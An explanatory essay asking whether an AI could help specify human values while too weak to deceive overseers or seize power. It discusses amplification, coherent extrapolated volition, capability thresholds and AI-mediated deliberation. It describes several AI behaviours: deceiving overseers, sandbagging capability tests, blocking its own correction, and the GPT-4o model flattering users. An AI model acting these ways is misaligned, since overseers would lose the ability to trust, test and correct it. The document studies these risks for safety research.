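# Whether an AI can be capable enough to help specify human values and still too weak to be dangerous

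## Specifying human values with the help of machines

Value specification is the task of stating what people value, or a procedure for finding it out, precisely enough to guide an AI system. It is part of AI alignment, the effort to build AI systems that act as people would want. The task matters most for systems much more capable than people, because people may be unable to stop such a system once it starts pursuing the wrong goal. One proposal is for people to work out the specification with help from AI systems of limited capability before anyone builds a stronger one. Critics doubt that this can work, because a system capable enough to help might already be capable enough to deceive its overseers or seize power.

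The proposal combines two approaches that the philosopher Nick Bostrom treated separately in his book *Superintelligence*. *Bostrom on Superintelligence 6* (2014), a blog post on the book, describes them as capability control, which limits what a system can do so that its motives hardly matter, and motivation selection, which gives the system motives that threaten nobody. Under the proposal, developers would limit the helper's capabilities to gain time to choose its successor's motives.

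Researchers often leave the phrase "human values" vague. Dale and Saad note this in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, and also doubt that human preferences are the right target, because humanity includes sociopaths and sadists. Whoever writes a specification therefore has to decide what counts as a value, and whose values count, before describing any.

### Why values are hard to write down

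Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave a much-cited illustration of the problem in *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007). A man in a wheelchair is outside a burning building, and his elderly mother is inside. He has an imaginary device, the Outcome Pump, which makes any result he can describe to it more probable. The device cannot take instructions in English, so he scans a photograph of his mother and enters a rule that favours outcomes in which she is farther from the centre of the building. The gas main then explodes and throws her body into the air, which satisfies the rule because he did not specify that she should be alive.

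He could add a clause against explosions, but then she might fall from an upstairs window and break her neck. He could demand that she survive, but he also cares whether she is badly burned, whether the rescue terrifies her and whether it kills someone else. He would accept the death of the family dog, though he would rather avoid it. His first rule looked safe because it never occurred to him to forbid blowing up the building, which no human rescuer would consider. Yudkowsky concludes that no wish smaller than an entire human morality is safe.

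In May 2024 he added a note to the essay because people had read it as claiming that advanced AI would fail to understand human values. He wrote that his point was about how much information a goal has to contain. The difference matters because if a machine can know a good deal about what people want before anyone has found a way to make those wants its goal, it might help people write them down.

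Developers of real systems have made a milder version of the man's mistake. In April 2025 OpenAI updated its GPT-4o model and, among other changes, added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the reward signals, the scores that steer a model during training. The new version flattered people, endorsed their doubts and fuelled their anger. OpenAI's early assessment, in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), was that the ratings and several other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding flattery in check, so the ratings were probably only one of the causes. OpenAI tested the update but still released it, partly because the few users who tried the model liked it. Their approval was a poor guide for the same reason that the ratings were.

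Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) described nearly this case seven years earlier in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*. They wrote that user satisfaction is easy to measure and usually tracks long-term benefit, but that an agent that maximises it may learn to manipulate users into giving high ratings.

### Direct and indirect specification

A direct specification lists the values themselves. The philosopher William Frankena's list of things good in themselves includes life, consciousness, activity, health, pleasure and happiness, along with 25 other entries. Yudkowsky's later account of the subject, Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, cites the list and calls it certainly incomplete. A list also locks in its writers' opinions. Arbital takes up the complaint that the ancient Greeks would have told a superintelligence (an AI far beyond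 human ability) to optimise for glorious deaths in battle.

An indirect specification names a procedure for finding the values. *Indirect normativity*, Pablo's entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives the example of specifying whatever a rational agent would value under idealised conditions. Developers already mix the two kinds. *Anthropic rewrites Claude’s guiding principles* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Anthropic was moving away from training its Claude models to follow a simple list. In the document that replaced the list, Anthropic asks for a "good, wise, and virtuous agent" that can handle moral uncertainty and disagreement. The company's staff set the standards but leave the model to decide much of how to apply them.

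The best-known indirect specification is coherent extrapolated volition, which Yudkowsky (2004) proposed as the goal for a superintelligence. He starts with an example in which Fred wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. Fred guesses box A and asks for it, but the diamond is in box B. Fred's decision is A, but his volition, in Yudkowsky's sense, is B, because he would ask for B if he knew where the diamond was. Extrapolating Fred's volition means working out what he would ask for if he were better informed.

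Extrapolation takes only a small step in the example of the boxes. The full definition takes much larger steps, to what people would wish if they "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and "had grown up farther together". The clause about the people we wished we were applies when, for example, Fred wants to kill Steve out of hatred but also believes that hatred never justifies killing and hopes to outgrow his own. Extrapolation then drops his wish to kill. The definition includes growing up together because people form their wishes in the company of others, so a prediction of each person thinking alone would get those wishes wrong.

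"Coherent" means that the AI acts only where the extrapolated wishes of many people agree. This is no majority vote, since strength counts: a strong and clear preference held by 10% of humanity might outweigh a minor and muddled one held by 60%. Yudkowsky names three quantities that should make the AI more cautious:

- spread, the degree to which the extrapolation gives unpredictable results;
- muddle, the degree to which a person's wishes contradict each other;
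- distance, the difficulty of explaining the result to the person as he is now.

All three weaken the case for preventing something more slowly than the case for doing something. If spread and muddle grow too large, the AI should call a programmer or shut itself down rather than guess.

People who disagree about values may still accept a common procedure, especially while nobody knows what it will produce. Arbital compares them to two physicists whose estimates of the electron's mass differ by a factor of a million. Both could accept an AI that weighed the evidence by rules they share, though neither would accept one that assumed the other's estimate.

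None of this is yet an instruction that a machine could follow. In 2004 Yudkowsky called the central computation "something complicated". Arbital concedes that even a phrase like "know more" is complicated and value-laden, and warns against making coherent extrapolated volition the target for a first advanced AI, recommending some limited task instead. Bostrom (2014), in *Hail Mary, Value Porosity, and Utility Diversification*, lists it among candidate first-best solutions that may be very difficult to implement. *Aligned to whom?*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, calls the whole discussion mostly a distraction for now, arguing that nobody can yet get any particular goal into an AI. Even a perfect specification of human values would not solve that problem.

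An indirect specification shortens the text that people have to write. The terms that remain are among the hardest, and people might want a machine's help with them.

### Amplification

Amplification combines a person and AI assistants into a more capable system. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, proposed it as a way to train AI on tasks too hard for any person to demonstrate or judge. His *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* (2017) compares amplification to AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays the board game Go. The program has a fast component that suggests moves, and a slow, 1,600-step search that uses the fast component repeatedly to find better ones. Training teaches the fast component to predict the move the search will choose. This improves the search, which gives the fast component better moves to predict.

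Christiano's capability amplification puts a person in the place of the search. Call the person H and the first assistant A0.

1. A0 learns to answer questions roughly as H would.
2. H takes a question that is too hard for A0, breaks it into parts, gives each part to a copy of A0, and combines the answers.
3. A new assistant, A1, learns to give in one quick step the answers that H and the copies of A0 reached slowly together.
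4. H takes on harder questions with copies of A1, and A2 learns from the results.

Christiano and colleagues write $\mathrm{Amplify}^H(A)$ for the team of H and several copies of an assistant A. In that notation each round trains the next assistant to match the current team:

$$A_{n+1} \approx \mathrm{Amplify}^H(A_n)$$

The growth can be quick. Suppose that H always asks ten subquestions and that each assistant matches its team perfectly. If A0 does the work of one H, then H plus ten copies of A0 do the work of 11, and so does A1. A2 then does the work of 111, and A3 of 1,111. Real training would fall short of this. Each new assistant also learns only to produce the team's answers, and may reach them by a quite different route from H's. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) describes a version with a safeguard: the team of human and model also oversees the model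 in training each time the target of imitation changes.

Christiano and colleagues work through one example in which values come up, the choice between two designs for a public transit system. H asks how useful each design is, what each costs and what could go wrong. The question of cost includes how to trade immediate costs against distant ones, which H divides into questions about interest rates on debt, the returns on other uses of the money, and "our intrinsic time preferences". Assistants can look up or estimate the first two. The third is how much less people care about a benefit merely because it comes later, which can't be settled by looking up figures.

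H could still split it, this time along the lines of extrapolated volition. One copy of the assistant reports how people actually trade present benefits against future ones. Another calculates what the same rate would mean for people alive in a hundred years, which most of the people asked have probably never worked out. A third gives the best arguments for and against giving later benefits less weight, and a fourth looks for evidence that people come to regret their impatience. H reads all this and might decide that the specification should discount a future benefit for the chance that it never arrives, but not just because it comes later. A1 then learns from that decision and many others like it.

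H makes the value judgment when combining the answers. Christiano and colleagues state explicitly that their method has no outside measure of a good answer, and that the goal is defined only by how H coordinates the copies. Go has such a measure because each game has a winner. If H weighs values wrongly, A1 learns that mistake along with everything else.

In the 2018 paper, Christiano and colleagues tested five small computational tasks, such as finding the shortest route between two points in a network, with a hand-written program in the role of H. The assistant learned each task almost as fast as one trained directly on correct answers. It also needed only tens of thousands of examples of how to split a question, while direct training needed tens of millions of solved questions. So the training loop can be stable and efficient when good ways of splitting the question exist. Christiano and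 colleagues say the experiments do not show whether people can find such ways for messy real questions.

### Stopping at a limit

Christiano hoped that repeated rounds would lead to very powerful systems that stay aligned. Bounded amplification uses the same loop but stops it at a chosen level of capability. H and many copies of the last assistant then work on the specification, and nobody trains a successor until they have finished. One attraction is that the team can do more than any single member, so people might get strong answers from fairly weak assistants.

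The reason for stopping is that people will make mistakes in the specification and need to correct them. OpenAI finished releasing its flattering model on a Friday and began to withdraw it the following Monday, which took about a day. The man with the Outcome Pump also had a way to correct mistakes, an Emergency Regret Button, but the device steers away from any future in which he presses it, and a burning beam falls on him as he reaches for it. If a system can prevent its own correction, an omission in its goal becomes permanent. The people who favour a limit therefore want the specification written and checked for omissions before a system exists that could override them.

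They also have to say where the limit lies. If it is too low, the assistants add nothing to what H could have worked out alone, but assistants that are too capable could mislead H about the text they are helping to write, or take control before it is finished. The proposal depends on whether any level of capability avoids both failures.

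## The objection and the two thresholds it compares

Critics answer that no such level exists. Their objection has four premises:

1. Real progress on value specification takes a very capable system.
2. A system that capable can deceive its overseers or seize power, or nearly can.
3. People cannot presume that the system shares their aims, because those aims are what they are trying to specify.
4. People cannot use the system's help without trusting it.

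### The case for each premise

Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of reasons to expect that advanced AI will kill everyone, contains a version of each premise, though mostly about a larger task, a "pivotal act". This is a single step big enough to stop everyone else from building a dangerous AI. Yudkowsky argues that no weak system can carry one out. People can't do this unaided today, so the AI would have to work out something they couldn't, and a system that capable is no longer weak enough for its weakness alone to make it safe.

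Part of this carries over to values. Philosophers have long argued about what is good without agreeing on a specification, so a helper that produced one would also be doing something people had failed to do. But much of the power in Yudkowsky's example of a pivotal act goes into overcoming rival developers who do not want to be stopped. An assistant does not have to overcome anyone to answer a question about how people trade present benefits against future ones. The claim that value specification takes a very capable system therefore needs its own support.

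*AGI Ruin* compares the link between usefulness and danger to driving. Nobody can build a system that can drive red cars but not blue ones, because whatever it learns about driving red cars works on blue cars too. If the comparison holds for values, a system that can work out how a person's judgments would change on reflection can also work out how to change them by other means. It also wouldn't need robots or a bank account to do harm. Yudkowsky thinks a system much smarter than people could probably get its way just by producing outputs that people look at. A draft specification would be one such output, and people would read it very closely.

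The premise about aims describes a circular problem, since people who could already give a system their own values would not need its help to state them. Carlsmith, in *AI for AI safety* (2025), quotes a similar complaint by Leahy and colleagues, who say that plans to use AI to align AI contain an "ordering error" because alignment has to come first. The premise holds even if the helper's aims are harmless or it has no real aims, because the people who rely on it would not be justified in assuming so.

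As for trust, *AGI Ruin* argues that if people can foresee every effect of an AI's plan, the AI is much weaker than they are in that domain. A plan worth asking for would go beyond what they can check. *Why I don't believe Superalignment will work* applies the same worry to interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model. Unless researchers have strong ways to verify the results, AIs could give them misleading or false ones. Claims about what humanity would want on reflection are much harder to test than claims about a model, which is a physical object people can run experiments on.

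### Ability, motive and what follows if a premise fails

The premises about what progress requires and what such a system could do both concern the system's ability. The premise about aims concerns what people know of the system's motive. The last premise concerns the overseers' ability to judge and contain what the system gives them.

The two claims about the system's ability are enough to show that every useful system is dangerous or close to it, but not that people should avoid such systems. Patients let surgeons operate on them, even though a surgeon could easily kill them, because they have grounds to trust surgeons and because colleagues are watching. The objection therefore needs its claims about motive and trust to rule out similar grounds for trust and similar oversight for AI.

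The objection needs all four premises to hold, but a different plan would work depending on which one fails. If fairly weak systems can help specify human values, developers can use a weak one, and its aims hardly matter. If a system can be strong at reasoning about values and poor at deception, developers can use that system, and its aims hardly matter either, but they would have to build it deliberately or be lucky enough to get it.

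If people can have good grounds to trust a system's motives, they could work with one that could overpower them. Carlsmith calls this the "spicy zone", in which AIs could disempower humanity and people depend on them to choose not to. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* suggests how people might build that trust. The first AI systems that match human researchers would not have to align a superintelligence immediately. They might only have to build a slightly more capable successor that people can still trust, and leave the next step to that one. This would make the first system's task much easier, but it relies on training that makes systems follow instructions and on the good behaviour carrying over to new tasks, which critics doubt. A chain of trustworthy successors also still needs a source for its account of human values, and a mistake early in the chain could pass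 down it unnoticed.

The remaining possibility, using an AI's help without trusting it, is disputed even among people who expect to get useful work from AI. If overseers can check a draft specification line by line and throw out the bad parts, they are protected against bad advice, but not against a system that breaks out of its computer while they are reading. For that, they also need safeguards on what the system can do.

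Carlsmith sorts the objections to using AI for safety work into three groups, which don't match these premises one to one. "Dangerous rogue options" means that any AI able to help could also take over. "Differential sabotage" means that an AI that wants power does worse work on safety than on other things. "Evaluation failures" occur when people can't tell whether the work is any good, and Carlsmith points out that some of these don't involve sabotage. A helper with no bad aims might write a specification that reads well and is wrong, much as GPT-4o learned to please its users without plotting against them. So someone who rejects the premise about aims still needs a way to check the specification.

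If all four premises are true, people have to make the progress themselves. According to Carlsmith, the leaders of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute were even more pessimistic in early 2024 and thought people should find ways to make humans smarter before attempting technical alignment.

### Defining the thresholds over a capability profile

Carlsmith's diagrams show capability as a single scale with two marks, usefulness and danger, to compare which an AI reaches first. A commenter on his essay called the single scale an obvious oversimplification, though a reasonable one for a toy model. Carlsmith replied that he had tried more complicated versions and preferred the simple one. The simple version leaves out too much for value specification, because the main reply to the objection is that an AI can be strong in useful skills and weak in dangerous ones, which a single scale can't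 show.

A capability profile avoids this by giving a system a separate score for each skill, $p = (x_1, x_2, \ldots, x_n)$. Let $U$ be the set of profiles with which a system would make a real difference to value specification, and $D$ the set with which it could deceive its overseers or seize power if it tried, given the safeguards in place. The usefulness threshold is the edge of $U$ and the danger threshold is the edge of $D$. The safe and useful region contains the profiles that are in $U$ but outside $D$:

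$$R = U \setminus D$$

With more than one skill, each threshold is a boundary rather than a single number, because many different combinations of scores may be just good enough to help or just dangerous enough to worry about. The critics' claim about ability is that $U$ lies entirely inside $D$, or extends so little beyond it that nobody could use the difference.

Both boundaries move with circumstances. Danger depends on the safeguards, so the same model might be outside $D$ in a closely watched laboratory and inside it on an open network. Carlsmith uses a similar test for what he calls the "sweet spot" of AI development. An AI may be in the sweet spot if, given the restrictions people have placed on it, none of its options for disempowering humanity would have more than a trivial chance of success. It could pass because the restrictions are good or because it doesn't make and follow plans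 of its own. Better safeguards widen the sweet spot, and AI systems might help build them.

The usefulness threshold depends on the task. Carlsmith suggests that helping people negotiate and coordinate may take less capability than alignment research. His follow-up essay, *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, sets the threshold for automating that research at or above the level of top human experts, and he still thinks there is "a real shot" at getting there safely. Neither claim establishes the threshold for helping to specify values. Finding contradictions in a draft may take far less than an expert's ability, while choosing between rival theories of the good may take more. People also have to get the system to use its ability. A model that could reason well about values but writes whatever its raters enjoy reading doesn't help specify them.

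The comparison also depends on whether one measures the capability profile of a model or of the joint system that contains it, a distinction Mateusz draws in *Bounded AI might be viable* (2025). A model gains skills when developers put it inside software that lets it act over many steps, and loses some when they monitor its reasoning. In amplification, the usefulness comes from the whole team of a person and many assistants, while the danger comes mainly from the assistants, acting with whatever access the team gives them.

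### An example with invented scores

Two skills are enough to show how the thresholds interact. Let $v$ be a system's score for value reasoning and $s$ its score for strategic deception, the ability to mislead people as part of a plan. All numbers here are invented. Suppose a system becomes useful at $v = 70$.

The size of the region depends on how much an AI's skill at deception improves along with its reasoning about values, and on whether that reasoning itself makes the AI more dangerous.

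| How deception grows | Danger begins when | Value of $v$ at that point | Safe and useful region |
|---|---|---|---|
| $s = 0.6v$ | $s = 60$ | 100 | $v$ from 70 to 100 |
| $s = v$ | $s = 60$ | 60 | none |
| $s = 0.6v$ | $s + 0.5v = 80$ | 72.7 | $v$ from 70 to 72.7 |

In the top row, deception rises six points for every ten points of value reasoning. A system that has just become useful has $s = 42$, below the danger threshold of 60, and developers can raise its value reasoning another 30 points before it reaches that threshold. In the middle row, the two skills rise at the same rate, so the system becomes dangerous at 60, ten points before it becomes useful.

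The bottom row keeps the top row's favourable growth rate but changes what counts as dangerous. A deceiver benefits from knowing what people want, what they fear and which arguments move them, and a good value reasoner knows all of that. So each point of $v$ now adds half a point to the danger directly, in addition to what it adds through $s$. Danger begins when $0.6v + 0.5v = 80$, which gives $v = 72.7$. The region still exists but is less than three points wide. If the developers' tests have an error of 5 points either way, a system that scores 71 might really be at 66 and useless, or at 76 and dangerous.

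For the general case, let $s = kv$ and let danger begin at $s + wv = d$, where $k$ is the rate at which deception grows with value reasoning and $w$ is the direct contribution of value reasoning to danger. Then danger begins at

$$v = \frac{d}{k + w}$$

and the region exists only if this is more than 70. With $w = 0$ and $d = 60$, as in the top two rows, $k$ has to be below about 0.86. That is a fairly weak condition. Separability in its strongest form would mean $k = 0$, a system that gets better at values without getting any better at deception, but the defenders of the proposal don't need that much. Even with $k = 0.8$ they would have a region from 70 to 75.

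Developers might lower $k$ by choosing different training data. In the bottom row, cutting it from 0.6 to 0.3 would push the start of danger back up to 100. Lowering $w$ is harder. They can't do it by teaching the system less about people, because that knowledge is a large part of what they want from it. Safeguards can compensate. In the bottom row, if better monitoring raised $d$ by a tenth, from 80 to 88, danger would begin at 80 instead of 72.7 and the region would be more than three times as wide. When the region is this narrow, small changes or mistakes on either side make a big difference.

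The straight lines are the least realistic part of the example, since real skills may stay flat for a long time and then jump. Neither threshold is likely to be sharp, either. But the example still separates two disagreements. People who think skills develop unevenly are arguing about $k$, while those who think understanding someone already means being able to manipulate them are arguing about $w$. The second group could be right even if deception develops very slowly.

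### When danger comes before usefulness

Carlsmith uses the term "no sweet spot view" for the belief that AIs will be able to disempower humanity by the time they can radically improve its safety. He draws the two thresholds in the same place, but adds in a note, crediting Owen Cotton-Barratt, that AIs might reach the danger threshold first. The middle row of the example shows this case.

It is worse for danger to begin before help than for both to begin at the same point. If both thresholds were at $v = 70$, developers who took the risk would at least get some help with the specification. If danger begins at 60 and help at 70, they have to go through ten points of risk before they get any help, and they may not survive that long.

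Mateusz expects that people who aren't malicious wouldn't bother to deploy a system they know can do great damage and little good. That seems right for a single-purpose machine, but nobody is likely to build a general-purpose model only to specify values. A model with $v = 65$ would be no use for specifying values but might still write excellent software, so a company would have good reason to run it. Systems in the dangerous stretch could therefore be common long before any system could help with values.

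There is some reason to expect this order, because a system that deceives its overseers only has to fool the few people who watch it, perhaps once, while a specification has to be right about everyone it covers, including in situations nobody has met yet. In 2004 Yudkowsky called wiping out humanity the easier problem, because developers could stumble on a self-improving system by trial and error, without understanding why it worked. His comparison supports the order only loosely, because it is about what developers have to achieve rather than which skill a given system acquires first.

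An AI could also become useful before it becomes dangerous. Successfully deceiving trained overseers takes a long-term plan, a hidden purpose and a story that stays consistent afterwards, none of which an AI needs to list objections to a draft or find two clauses that conflict. If such modest help counts as a real difference, usefulness probably comes first. If only a finished specification counts, the threshold for usefulness is much higher, and the AI is much more likely to become dangerous before reaching it.

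### The Goldilocks Zone conjecture

Mateusz states the optimistic view most explicitly, in a post he wrote at the research organisation Convergence Analysis. He imagines a space with one dimension for every AI capability. One boundary in this space marks where capabilities are enough to deliver much of what people hope to get from superintelligence, and another marks where they create the risk of catastrophe. The "Goldilocks Zone of Capabilities" lies between the two. He conjectures that "it is possible to safely elicit the key benefits of superintelligence" from systems that stay inside the zone.

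Such systems would be strong at some skills and weak at others, so each would be useful only in certain domains. Mateusz's existing example is AlphaFold, an AI system for biological research, which might remove bottlenecks in biology and has no prospect of causing an existential catastrophe on its own. For cases where developers are unsure whether a system is below the danger boundary, he adds a second protection, the ability to interrupt it. He compares working near the boundary to playing with fire while keeping enough extinguishers in stock.

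Being able to interrupt a system helps only if people notice the problem. Mateusz assumes that a system's effects will become noticeable before they become unacceptable, which is reasonable for a laboratory robot that starts to damage equipment. But a flaw in a value specification may have no effect until somebody gives the specification to a much stronger system, and by then it would be pointless to interrupt the weak helper that wrote it.

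Mateusz does not claim that his approach covers work like specifying human values. He writes that to build a bounded system for a domain, people have to know enough about the domain to be sure the system's effects will stay within bounds. This rules out domains with large, poorly understood risks, and his example is automating AI alignment research. Specifying values is part of alignment and fits this description at least as well as the rest of alignment does. The conjecture could therefore be true of medicine and engineering even if no level of capability were both safe and useful for specifying values.

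Mateusz does allow for subtasks that people can reliably oversee or verify. In the public transit example, a person could check the assistants' figures for interest rates, but not their answer on how much the future ought to count. Under his rule, bounded systems could do much of the work that informs a value judgment but could make few of the judgments themselves.

One of his own examples shows why values are an awkward case. He describes a laboratory assistant that searches for new drugs and tests them on cells or miniature organs grown for the purpose. Among other things, it must be able to read the scientific literature and design experiments. The first thing it must *not* be able to do is model human psychology and social dynamics well. This division works because a drug has the same effect on a cell whether or not the machine that found it understands people. An assistant that helped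 specify human values would need the understanding of psychology that this one must lack.

In the invented scores, the drug assistant has a $w$ near zero because skill at chemistry adds little to the danger from deception. A value reasoner's $w$ is probably not near zero. Mateusz calls a domain high-risk when the skills that do good in it are hard to separate from those that do damage, and he includes psychotherapy as an example. He also counts problems that seem too difficult for people to solve without AI as high-risk. Value specification seems to fit both descriptions.

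### Does the region exist, and could anyone use it?

The objection that no AI is both capable enough to help specify human values and too weak to be dangerous may concern whether this range of capability exists, whether developers can build an AI within it, whether they can tell that they have done so, or whether they can keep the AI there. The proposal works only if the answer to all four questions is yes. It matters which one a critic doubts, because the remedies differ.

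Whether the region exists depends on the skills, the task and the safeguards, not on how careful any particular company is. If $U$ lies inside $D$, slower development won't help. Only better safeguards or a lower standard for what counts as useful could create the region.

Whether developers can hit the region depends on how wide it is compared with the size of their steps. Carlsmith describes the worry that AI progress will "blow through" the sweet spot too fast for it to matter, which could happen because the sweet spot is small, progress is fast or nobody manages to slow down. Suppose one round of training adds 8 points to $v$. In the bottom row of the table, a system at 64 would move to 72 and land inside the region, but a system at 66 would move to 74 and jump over it. In the top row, where the region is 30 points wide, no developer taking steps of 8 could miss it. A single round of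 amplification can also be a large step, which is a good reason to use fewer copies, or train for shorter periods, as the limit comes closer.

Telling whether a system is in the region is harder than the error of 5 points suggests. An ordinary measurement error is as likely to be too high as too low, and testers can shrink it by repeating the test. With an error of 5 points, they can be sure a system is in the region only if its score is at least 5 points from each edge, which requires a region at least 10 points wide. A score for deception can also be wrong because the system misleads the testers. *AGI Ruin* points out that an AI with enough strategic awareness can deceive people about how smart it is and whether it has strategic awareness at all. A system with a true $s$ of 65 might fail the tests on purpose and score 45, and it might do so every time, so the score becomes less reliable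 as the danger grows. Carlsmith, who credits the point to Catherine Brewer, lists the difficulty of knowing when one is in the sweet spot among the reasons people might fail to benefit from it.

Developers could avoid part of this problem by testing early. A system far below the danger threshold is bad at deception, so its scores are more believable, and testing a series of weak systems would show how fast $s$ grows with $v$. Developers could then estimate where danger begins without trusting a system that is close to that point. The estimate would depend on the trend continuing, and *AGI Ruin* gives a reason to doubt that it would. Some behaviour may first appear when a system has a real chance of defeating its developers, because before then it has nothing to gain by trying. Tests on weaker systems would miss that behaviour even if those systems answered honestly.

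Even if developers build a system that falls between the two thresholds, it might not stay there, since it could learn more or people could connect it to other tools. A rival could also build a stronger system.

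## How capable a system must be to help specify values

The critics start by claiming that real progress on value specification requires a very capable system. People have specified values for narrow purposes without AI, but slowly. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) describes how Americans rewrote the rules for allocating donated kidneys. In the early 2000s, the rules counted a patient's time on the waiting list and the extra years of life doctors expected from a transplant. People objected that this might discriminate against the elderly and overlook urgent cases. Over 20 years and many rounds of public consultation, those involved arrived at a formula that weighs ten variables, which doctors and patient groups praised.

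An AI system could do several jobs in a process like this one. In roughly ascending order of difficulty, they are:

1. recording and summarising what people say;
2. finding statements that a divided group accepts;
3. predicting people's judgments in new cases;
4. drafting a written constitution and testing it;
5. resolving conflicts between values through long reflection;
6. producing a specification that still holds when a far stronger system optimises for it.

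The last job becomes necessary when the specification is meant to guide a superintelligence. The kidney formula didn't require it, because the doctors who apply the formula are no more capable than the people who wrote it.

### Recording opinions and finding common ground

Recording and summarising take very little general ability. On platforms such as Pol.is and Remesh, people post short statements and vote on each other's. Machine-learning methods then group the people who vote alike and pick out the statements that unite or divide the groups. These methods work from the votes and make little use of what the statements mean, so they can't capture anyone's reasons.

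Google DeepMind used language models to build a mediator called the Habermas Machine. It is named after Jürgen Habermas, a theorist who proposed that rational people would reach agreement if they deliberated under ideal conditions. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested it on British adults, usually in groups of five. Each person spends five minutes writing a private opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafts a set of candidate statements for the group, for example 32. A second model predicts how each person would rank the drafts, based on their written opinion. The system treats the predicted rankings as votes in an election and shows people the winners. They write criticisms of the statement they like best, and the system uses these to produce a new set.

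To compare the machine with human mediators, Tessler and colleagues recruited 75 groups of six and made one randomly chosen member of each group the mediator. The mediators were trained and promised a generous bonus each time the group preferred their statement. The groups still preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time. Part of this modest lead over amateurs may come from length, since the machine's statements averaged about 126 words and the mediators' 105. But people endorsed the machine's statements more strongly even after an adjustment for length. Outside raters found the machine's statements clearer and more informative, but no better at summarising the opinions fairly or including the minority's view.

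The round of criticism mattered more. People preferred the revised statement to the original between 64% and 68% of the time. The revision also raised the weight of minority opinions from 0.29 to 0.36, when minorities made up 29% of a group on average. In one set of groups, the share whose members all took the same side of a question rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. In a separate experiment, people who only read each other's opinions moved no closer to agreement.

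Both parts of the Habermas Machine were versions of Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model from 2022, which DeepMind trained further on data from earlier groups. Tessler and colleagues also tried Gemini 1.5 Pro, a larger and newer model, with written instructions instead of the extra training, and found evidence that the older model did better. They also found that the simulated election contributed most to the statements' success. With the right training and a good voting procedure, a model too weak to seize power was enough for this job.

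It is less clear how much this job contributes to a specification. Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that people may endorse a statement because it describes a "settled disagreement" fairly, even if it doesn't match their own view. Such a statement can be accurate and popular without specifying what an AI should do. The machine also can't check facts, so a badly informed group may get a badly informed statement. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports Volpe's objection that a system built to maximise consensus may undermine deliberation, in which people think and speak for themselves.

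One alternative is to return several statements. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) describes a method that produces $k$ statements for $n$ people and counts each statement as satisfying the $n/k$ people who support it most. With 100 people and five statements, each statement has to represent 20 people. This keeps disagreements visible, which suits coherent extrapolated volition because the AI has to identify which wishes conflict.

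Some of the remaining obstacles are unrelated to capability, so a stronger model would not remove them. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) reviews a study in which people were less willing to take part in a deliberation if AI facilitated it, especially if they were already sceptical of AI. *Can LLMs advance democratic values?* (2024) argues for keeping language models well away from formal democratic decisions but allowing them a role in informal public debate.

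### Predicting what people would decide

The Habermas Machine already predicts how each person would rank its drafts from a paragraph that person wrote, instead of asking them to rank every draft. A specification needs prediction on a much larger scale because it has to cover cases that nobody has discussed.

Jan Leike, an alignment researcher then at OpenAI, proposed a way to do this in *A proposal for importing society's values*, a March 2023 post on his blog, *Musings on the Alignment Problem*. He starts from the "mini-public", a small group of randomly chosen citizens who study a question, discuss it and reach a decision. A reasonably representative one costs hundreds of thousands of dollars, and AI systems face millions of value questions. At $300,000 each, a million mini-publics would cost $300 billion. Leike therefore wants people to hold a limited number of real deliberations and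 language models to simulate the rest.

Developers would collect questions that depend on values, such as how a chatbot should answer someone who asks about abortion. They would hire people of varied backgrounds to deliberate on these questions, with AI assistants gathering facts and explaining the issues, and would record the deliberations. Each participant would also write a page or two about the experiences and convictions behind their views. A language model would then learn from these records to imitate each participant. For a new question, copies of the model with different backgrounds would discuss it and reach an answer by voting or negotiating a compromise. Leike imagines a button beside every ChatGPT reply that lets a user dispute it and start such a discussion, which the user can read or join.

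Leike estimated that OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo produced text about 200 times more cheaply than the fastest typist on the American minimum wage, so a dollar bought tens of hours of simulated deliberation. He thought the language models of 2023 were good enough for a prototype. The most important test he named is whether a simulated mini-public reaches the same decision as a real one on the same question. It is also the most expensive test, because it requires convening a real mini-public.

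Leike lists problems with his own proposal. The people who record the deliberations have far more influence than everyone else. Language models bring stereotypes from their training data, and do worst on rare views and on situations unlike those they learned from. If the result is bad, nobody is to blame. For reasons like these, he wanted real people to stay involved in important decisions. *Habermolt* (2026), which has AI representatives deliberate on people's behalf, gives a practical reason for delegating more to AI. AI mediators can take in far more opinions than a human facilitator, but participants still have to read, write and come back, so human attention limits how far deliberation can scale.

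Leike calls his proposal a concrete step towards coherent extrapolated volition, but he leaves out most of the extrapolation. The simulated people hold the values that real people hold now. When real people change their minds, developers record new deliberations and train the model again. Moral progress therefore happens at human speed, which Leike counts as a disadvantage. Leaving out most of the extrapolation also means that a fairly weak system could do the job, because it only has to imitate people, not work out what they would come to think.

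### The dispute over what language models already know

Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, claimed that GPT-4 was well on the way to solving an even larger part of the problem. He distinguished understanding human values from identifying them. A system that only understands them might lie about them or say nothing. Identifying them, in his sense, means having something people can ask about any outcome and get answers that roughly match an ordinary person's judgment. GPT-4 gave sensible answers to ethical questions and usually did what people meant. Barnett expected that people would soon be able to use a model's judgments of whether outcomes were good as an adequate "human value function".

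He argued that Yudkowsky and others at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had described two hard problems, specifying human values and getting an AI to pursue them. If the first had turned out easier than they expected, he said, they should be more optimistic about alignment as a whole. He did not claim that GPT-4 cared about those values.

Yudkowsky replied that he had never expected a superintelligence to have trouble predicting what people would approve of. He thinks the difficulty is in shaping what a system wants, which is a separate problem. Another critic compared asking GPT-4 what is good to phoning a stranger to ask. A program that dials a random number is very short, the critic argued, and nobody thinks it solves alignment. A defender of Barnett answered that a stranger would be slow and lack most of the context, whereas a language model could be part of the larger system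 and consider every decision as it came up.

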